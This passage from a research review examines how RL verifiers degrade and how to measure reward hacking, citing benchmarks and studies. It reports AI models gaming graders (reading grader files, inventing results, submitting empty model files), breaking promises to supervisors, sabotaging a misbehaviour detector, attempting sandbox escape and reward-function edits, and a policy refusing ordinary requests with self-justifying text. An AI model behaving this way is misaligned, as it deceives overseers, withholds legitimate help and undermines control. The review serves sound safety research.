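| Wrong but accepted, as a share of all outputs | 0.70 × 5% = 3.5% | 0.30 × 15% = 4.5% |
| Training reward | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| Wrong share of rewarded outputs | 3.5 / 33.5 = 10.4% | 4.5 / 74.5 = 6.0% |

The verifier is now three times as likely to accept a wrong output, but the share of rewards going to wrong outputs has fallen by more than a third because the policy makes far fewer mistakes.

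The degradation still matters on prompts that the policy cannot solve. If all eight outputs in a group are wrong and the verifier errs independently on each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% at the start and 1 − 0.85⁸ = 73% at the end. GRPO then reinforces a wrong answer, unless the verifier accepts all eight.

The same blind spot affects two measures in Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies. The survey proposes giving a panel the robot runs that the training verifier passed at each checkpoint and reporting the share the panel rejects. In the example above, that share would fall. The survey also proposes a transfer ratio:

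transfer ratio = gain in the panel's score / gain in the training verifier's score

A ratio of 1 means the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training reward rose. The example gives 40 / 41 = 0.98, which looks almost perfect. Both measures show how much of the reward is genuine, but not whether the verifier has become easier to fool.

To calculate the false-positive rate, researchers also need to know how many of the rejected outputs were wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the answer is all of them, and the rate follows from the pass rate p and the wrong share s of the passes:

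FPR = s·p / (s·p + 1 − p)

Otherwise the panel has to label a sample of rejected outputs too.

A single false-positive rate can also mislead when the verifier checks only one part of the task. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied school arithmetic problems that required a correct answer in a box. Training raised the share of answers in a box from 42% to 98%. Among answers that failed the task, the share in a box rose from 16% to 96%. A verifier that checks only for a box accepts all of these boxed wrong answers, so its false-positive rate for the whole task also rises from 16% to 96%, even if it detects boxes perfectly.

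The same thing happens to the checker's AUROC for telling successes from failures, in which a tie counts as half. A perfect box checker always ranks a success above an unboxed failure and ties with a boxed one. If q is the share of failures that are in a box, then

AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

This falls from 0.92 to 0.52, almost to chance, because the policy has learned to use boxes. Reporting missing boxes and wrong answers separately would avoid mistaking this drop for a worse verifier.

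A false alarm can do damage if it leads developers to retrain the verifier on the policy's latest outputs, which contain few examples of the failure it should detect. In an experiment with preregistered predictions, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such retraining made the verifier worse at detecting the failure in outputs from other sources. Keeping examples of the failure in the training data prevented this.

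### A test that separates the two causes

To separate greater ability from movement towards blind spots, researchers need policies that improved without ever earning reward from the verifier. A full test would have six steps:

1. Freeze the verifier, including its prompt and settings, and set aside test prompts that no run trains on.
2. Train policies against the verifier with several random seeds, saving checkpoints from step 0 onwards.
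3. Repeat the runs from the same starting weights with a gold check as the reward.
4. Find other models that never trained against the verifier and match the checkpoints in accuracy on the test prompts.
5. Score the outputs of every checkpoint and model with the frozen verifier, a second verifier, and a panel that supplied no reward in any run.
6. Have the panel label both accepted and rejected outputs without knowing which policy wrote them, then report the false-positive rate at each checkpoint, by kind of error and with a confidence interval.

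The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Policy | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 5% |
| Trained on the gold check | 50% | 9% |
| Other model, no training in the experiment | 50% | 10% |
| Trained against the verifier | 50% | 24% |

The verifier's mistakes never earned the gold-trained policy any reward, so the rise from 5% to 9% reflects its greater ability and any general effect of reinforcement learning. The two sets of runs differ only in their reward, so the further 15 points in the last row come from using the verifier as the reward. The other model's rate is close to the gold-trained policy's, which suggests that ability explains most of the rise from 5% to 9%. A very different rate would mean that accuracy alone does not determine how hard a model's errors are to catch.

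If training against the verifier lowers the policy's accuracy below its starting level, no gold-trained checkpoint would be a fair match. The researchers would then have to compare the policy with a weaker model from among the other models.

If the verifier that supplied the reward makes more mistakes but the second verifier does not, the policy has probably found weaknesses that the second verifier doesn't share. If both make more mistakes, the policy's errors may be subtler, or the verifiers may share a weakness. Comparing this policy with the gold-trained one helps to decide between these two explanations.

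All these comparisons need enough wrong outputs. With 300 independent wrong outputs at each checkpoint, the 95% interval is roughly 2.5% to 7.5% for a measured rate of 5%, and roughly 11% to 19% for a rate of 15%. Collecting that many takes about 430 samples at 30% accuracy and 1,000 at 70%.

Several outputs from one prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts, because a verifier tends to repeat its mistakes when the prompt is the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight outputs to the same prompt. At that correlation, 300 wrong outputs drawn eight to a prompt provide about as much information as 300 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 64 independent ones, and the intervals for 5% and 15% would overlap. Sampling one output from each of many prompts is therefore better. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

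Existing reporting protocols include parts of this test. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, reporting a true reward alongside the training reward, and giving results for more than one model family, broken down by category. In their survey, Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the verifier's error on outputs from the first and last checkpoints, labelling both sets in the same way, and searching for inputs that the verifier wrongly accepts. Either protocol would show that a verifier had degraded, but not why, unless a gold-trained run was included.

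### When the policy also fools the gold judge

Moya and colleagues proved that the training log cannot reveal errors the verifier accepted, so the test depends on the gold check. The gold check is often a stronger language model, and a policy can learn to fool that model without ever earning reward from it.

This happened in the experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored example answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate those scores. The smaller models then served as judges in training runs of up to 1,200 steps, while the gold judge scored the policies on separate prompts.

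With judges that scored without reasoning first, the gold judge revealed the hacking, because its score fell while the training reward approached its maximum. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the training reward and the gold score both rose. The gold score increased slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which looks like a breakthrough on a graph.

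The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text justifying it. The gold judge rated these outputs highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The policy also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the experiment, although OpenAI made both it and the gold judge.

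The policies that fooled the gold judge had been trained against smaller judges that copied its written reasoning before further training. Policies trained against judges that learned from its scores alone did not fool it. Yet two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, scoring 85.9 with the copied reasoning and 85.1 without it, where 100 is perfect agreement. A training judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge may share its weaknesses, and an agreement score can fail to show this.

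A panel of models from different companies reduces the risk. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so a policy that fooled just one of them would have lowered the error count. This makes their error shares conservative. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the judgments of medical and science experts about as well as individual panel members did. But GPT-4 models wrote the answers in that comparison, so it does not show how reliable the panel was on outputs from late in training. The panel members may also make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading judges together provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

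Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but it cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric itself.

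An exact check avoids the problem on tasks that allow one. Arunkumar and colleagues calculated the true reward with a program, so a persuasive explanation could not affect it. In their run with the recall-only verifier, the verifier's score ended at 0.974 while the true reward was 0.692. A developer can also test a general-purpose judge on questions with known answers that are hidden from the judge, as Zhou did in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. For tasks without exact answers, people should read a sample of the highest-scoring outputs, especially after a sudden jump in the score.

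Errors in the gold check can also make a sound verifier appear to get worse as the policy improves. Suppose the verifier is perfect but the gold check wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs. At 30% accuracy, the gold check marks 70% + 0.6% = 70.6% of outputs wrong. The verifier accepts the 0.6%, so its apparent false-positive rate is 0.6 / 70.6 = 0.8%. At 90% accuracy, the gold check marks 10% + 1.8% = 11.8% wrong, and the apparent rate rises to 1.8 / 11.8 = 15%. Comparison with the gold-trained run at equal accuracy removes most of this false trend, because that run should show it too.

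### Checkers with a reference answer

Rule-based checkers compare an answer with a reference. Huang and colleagues found that these checkers seldom accept a wrong answer in mathematics. It is still uncertain whether they degrade during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi, whose search covered studies up to September 2026, call such degradation a hypothesis for checkers that use a reference. They note that the main evidence for it is the fall from 68% to 17%, which involved neither a reference answer nor reinforcement learning.

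The survey describes a clear decline in reward accuracy when a policy's own majority answer serves as the reference. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. But the reference changed along with the policy, so this decline doesn't show that a fixed verifier gets worse on new outputs.

Experiments with planted faults show that a fixed checker can get worse even with a correct reference. Egashira and colleagues point out that it can also improve, because a policy may learn to avoid outputs the checker wrongly rejects. Neither observation shows how often natural faults in a widely used checker get worse during training.

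Among more recent work, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It compares two checkers for mathematics. The default checker looks for a boxed answer and otherwise takes the last number in the output. The strict one accepts only boxed answers. Some policies trained on the default checker stopped using boxes. In two of three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model and a reward term for length, strict accuracy ended at 16.5% and 7.7% while default accuracy stayed high. In a smaller model's runs, the two checkers differed by more than ten points in only 5 of 3,717 evaluations. Training on the strict checker removed the drift away from boxed answers without lowering default accuracy.

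The gap between the checkers shows that training can move a policy towards outputs that only the looser checker accepts. The gap doesn't measure a false-positive rate, because many of the unboxed answers may be correct. No published study appears to track the false-positive rate across checkpoints for a widely used checker with a reference answer.

Zhang's experiment with weak programming tests comes close, but it mainly measured the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests. That share stayed near 15%, but the false-positive rate could still have risen. In the earlier example, where the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, the formula above gives a false-positive rate of 13.0% at the start and 18.4% at the end, assuming the tests accept every correct program. The pass rate at each checkpoint would therefore be enough to make a first estimate of whether the tests had degraded.

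## What tests of finished models reveal about how they were trained

People outside an AI company rarely have its verifiers, checkpoints or training logs, but they can give its released models tasks with loopholes and count how often the models use them. Training is only one of the things that affect this count, so it is risky to infer from a high count that the developer's verifiers rewarded cheating, or from a low count that they did not.

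### Cheating rates in released models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, tracing faults in server logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution and some shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers but copied the list from a file meant for the grader. Asked to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, made up plausible figures and submitted an empty model file.

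Fixed rules classified each run from a record of its commands and files. Thaman reviewed 50 of the flagged runs and found that 47 were clear exploits. A run counts as an exploit even if its answer is right, as o3's was, so the exploit rate is not a false-positive rate.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
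| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman then closed many of the shortcuts by hiding the grader's files, protecting the scoring code and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). A tester who had used only the hardened tasks would have found about an eighth as much cheating, even though the models' weights and training were the same.

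The security company Gray Swan (2026) announced another benchmark on 1 December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Gray Swan's announcement puts the lowest rate at 0.7%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

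The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and very different habits can produce the same average. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats one time in 25 in every scenario. The first pattern would suggest that the model has learned a particular trick, and the second that it has a weak general tendency to cheat. Rates for each scenario would distinguish them. Gray Swan says that reward hacking is "often learned in training", but even these rates would show only how the models behave now.

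### RLVR-trained models against others

Thaman looked for the effect of training by comparing two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, but trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model. The exploit rate was 13.9% for R1-Zero and 0.6% for V3, and the gap was similar in all four task families.

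R1-Zero and V3 share a pretrained model, so pretraining cannot explain that gap, but differences in their later training could. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, and it also skipped the training on examples that may have taught V3 to do tasks as asked. Thaman therefore treats the comparison as observational. Testing the shared pretrained model would help separate these explanations, if that model can attempt the tasks at all. A rate near V3's 0.6% would suggest that reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's rate, and a rate near R1-Zero's 13.9% would suggest that V3's later training lowered its rate.

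OpenAI's models show the same pattern, with exploit rates from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Neither Claude 4.5 model used an exploit on the standard tasks, although Thaman counts reinforcement learning as part of both models' training too.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison using logic puzzles about trains. The model is told what cars each train has and which trains went east, and it has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this shortcut, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of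 names fails.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | presumed | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 0 |
| GPT-5 | presumed | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | yes | 0 each |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | no | 0 each |
| Five OpenAI chat models, including GPT-4o | presumed not | 0 each |

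Every model that took shortcuts is in the RLVR group, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to such models. But the comparison is confounded. OpenAI does not publish how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which of them had RLVR. The two groups also differ in data, size and amount of reasoning. On the full set of puzzles, GPT-5 mini at high effort produced 13.1 million tokens, while GPT-4o produced only 0.3 million. Changing GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort, with no change in its training, raised its number of shortcuts from 0 to 83.

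The Ministral models should be the best control because they reason at length but had no RLVR. However, only 47% to 61% of their answers had valid syntax, and an answer that the verifier cannot parse cannot count as a shortcut. Both OLMo-3 models had RLVR and took no shortcuts, so a count of zero does not show that a model had no RLVR.

The most informative pair in the table is OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, because the second had the same kind of training for longer. The count rose from 0 for OLMo-3 to 13 for OLMo-3.1. If the two models were equally prone to shortcuts, the chance that all 13 would come from OLMo-3.1 is 0.5¹³, or about one in 8,000. Longer training probably caused the rise, but the comparison does not show which verifier or task led to it.

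### Two runs that differ only in the verifier

Helff and colleagues then tested the verifier's effect on training directly, which they could not do by comparing released models. They trained two copies of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, taken from a stage before its RLVR, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. The weak verifier supplied the reward for one copy, and the verifier that renames the trains supplied it for the other. Both runs used the same puzzles, algorithm and computing budget.

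In the run with the weak verifier, the two verifiers' scores were similar until about step 250. After that, the weak verifier's score kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the other run, the two scores stayed together throughout. Training clearly exploited the weak verifier, but true reward in that run stalled instead of falling, so this is not reward hacking in the strict sense.

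Unlike in the first comparison, differences in size, data or reasoning effort cannot explain this result, because both copies began as the same model. The result could still be due to chance, since the researchers ran each condition only once, but the gap was large and kept growing, which makes that less likely.

The experiment shows that a weak verifier can produce these shortcuts, but not that GPT-5 nano learned them in the same way. The released OLMo-3 7B model had taken no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, so the experiment also shows that testing a finished model can reveal little about what further training would do.

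### Comparing stages of one training run

A developer with saved checkpoints can compare a model with its earlier versions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It measures reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so an ordinary cheating test may not detect reward-seeking.

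The researchers gave two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders want honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but needed that tool to finish.

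| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint might simply have absorbed the documents better. To examine this, Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between different parties over harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader when it was one of the parties, while the results changed much less in other conflicts, such as users against company leaders. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

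The weights are not strictly frozen in this test, because the researchers fine-tune copies of each checkpoint. But every checkpoint gets the same fine-tuning, so the checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they have had. The design therefore isolates the effect of training much better than any comparison between released models. It still cannot show which rewards caused the change. That would require a parallel run with a better verifier, as in the test for verifier degradation.

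Recent theory suggests why reinforcement learning would favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise come to dominate, even if it starts out very rare, when training is diverse enough.

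Suppose a policy trains equally on 100 environments. One environment has a trick that works only there, and the policy uses it in 5% of its outputs in that environment, which is 0.05% of its outputs overall. In every environment, the policy also works out what the grader checks and writes for the grader in 0.1% of its outputs. If both behaviors always earn reward, the general habit is rewarded twice as often as the trick. If the policy trained only on the environment with the trick, the trick would be rewarded 50 times as often as the habit.

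A trait can also spread without a direct reward, so a finished model may have a habit that no verifier rewarded. Soubki and colleagues saw this in their experiment with hints. They also found that patterns in a model's internal activity shifted over 20 steps of GRPO on school arithmetic, although the reward depended only on correct answers.

### Why a low rate is weak evidence of clean training

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model's training rewarded exploits, and that 60% of models with such training would pass a cheating test, compared with 90% of models without it. A pass then lowers the chance only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 40%. These figures are invented, but several findings suggest that many models whose training rewarded exploits would pass.

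Later training can suppress reward hacking without removing the ability to do it. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which training on a gold reward reduced the hacking rate to 3%, though the model could still hack. A test of the finished model would have shown little hacking, even though earlier training had taught the model to hack.

Thaman's harder tasks provide weak evidence of the same thing in released models. These tasks offered the same shortcuts as before, but the honest solution took about 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more often. Longer runs give models more opportunities to cheat, but that could explain at most a doubling of the rate. The rates for o3 and R1-Zero rose by less than that, while GPT-4o's rose more than fourfold and DeepSeek-V3's more than sixfold. Both Claude 4.5 models went from zero to a measurable rate, although the increases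 for the individual Claude models are too small to be statistically significant. Easy tasks therefore seem to understate the tendency to cheat in models with low rates.

The test may also lack the conditions under which the model learned to cheat. GPT-5 mini never failed Helff and colleagues' test at low effort but failed it 83 times at high effort.

Models also sometimes recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which a model notices the conflict between grader and users, concludes that the real graders will reward siding with the users, and does so. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its program in the style that users preferred. Such a model scores well because it is seeking reward. The researchers put the false beliefs into the weights partly because a model can more easily recognise a test when the preference is written in the prompt. OpenAI reports that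 models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

### Why a high rate does not identify its cause

A model can learn to cheat without a faulty verifier. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a few bad examples in the fine-tuning data can be enough, and a model may not even need examples. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack but did not demonstrate hacking. Some of the documents made the models hack more, and others made them hack less. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, but it means that ordinary text about AI could affect a model's cheating rate.

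The task itself can also raise the rate. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a security exercise that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems. Training presumably affected how far the model went, but it might not have attempted the break-in if the exercise had been solvable.

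AISI used a language model to review runs from its security exercises for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. Every model it tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes. When asked about these actions afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time and often described them as allowed. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, so a high cheating rate could partly reflect unclear instructions.

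More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. This is reasonable, since something other than capability must explain the differences. But developers differ in their data, verifiers, safety training and instructions all at once, so we cannot tell from cheating rates alone which of these matters.

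Even a developer with its own records may not be able to determine why a model misbehaved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns several incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards during security tests, took unauthorised actions on real systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It suspects that changes to its training environments explain why one contributing problem, biased reasoning, has become less common in newer models.

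### Models that researchers trained on loopholes

Tests are easier to interpret when researchers know the model's history. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that others had deliberately trained to hack rewards, and compared each with its original version. They measured how many percentage points more often a model used a programming style when it believed that the grader preferred that style.

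| Model | Original version | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The method detected the training both times, but only because the original versions were available for comparison. Without them, a tester would have ranked the Kimi model that had learned to hack as less reward-seeking than the original gpt-oss-120b.

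Anthropic has run two larger studies of this kind. In the first, from November 2025, researchers gave a pretrained model hints on manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also began to deceive, and when asked to help write code for the study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. In a comparison run that penalised hacking, misbehaviour on the researchers' tests did not increase.

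The study also shows that testing a finished model only in conversation can miss misbehavior. Further training on human feedback made the model look well behaved in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming.

Attempts to repeat the study outside Anthropic suggest that these wider effects are not a reliable sign of reward hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom got open models to hack rewards consistently, but only some of the broader misbehaviour followed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that learned to use loopholes without becoming severely misaligned. A model can therefore pass a general test of its behaviour even if it hacked rewards extensively during training.

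The second Anthropic study, from August 2026, comes closest to testing the effects of a developer's own faulty verifiers. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that a review in April had found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of the environments Anthropic used for training. Researchers then trained a model on 80 real environments in which hacking had occurred or seemed possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other systems and change its own reward function. Neither the model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved that way to a similar degree.

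The researchers had the same model from before the training, so they could attribute the change to the 80 environments. The released models' better behaviour does not show that their training was free of loopholes, because Anthropic had probably trained some of them while the faulty environments were still in use. Those models may have had too little exposure to the loopholes to change their behaviour, or other training may have counteracted the effect.

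An audit made up of ordinary conversations would have passed the model that was deliberately trained on dozens of known loopholes. According to the blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model was no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused when someone tried to talk it into escaping. It went along with both requests when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

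Similarly, Anthropic's pre-release checks did not indicate misalignment as severe as that in the real incidents. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules.
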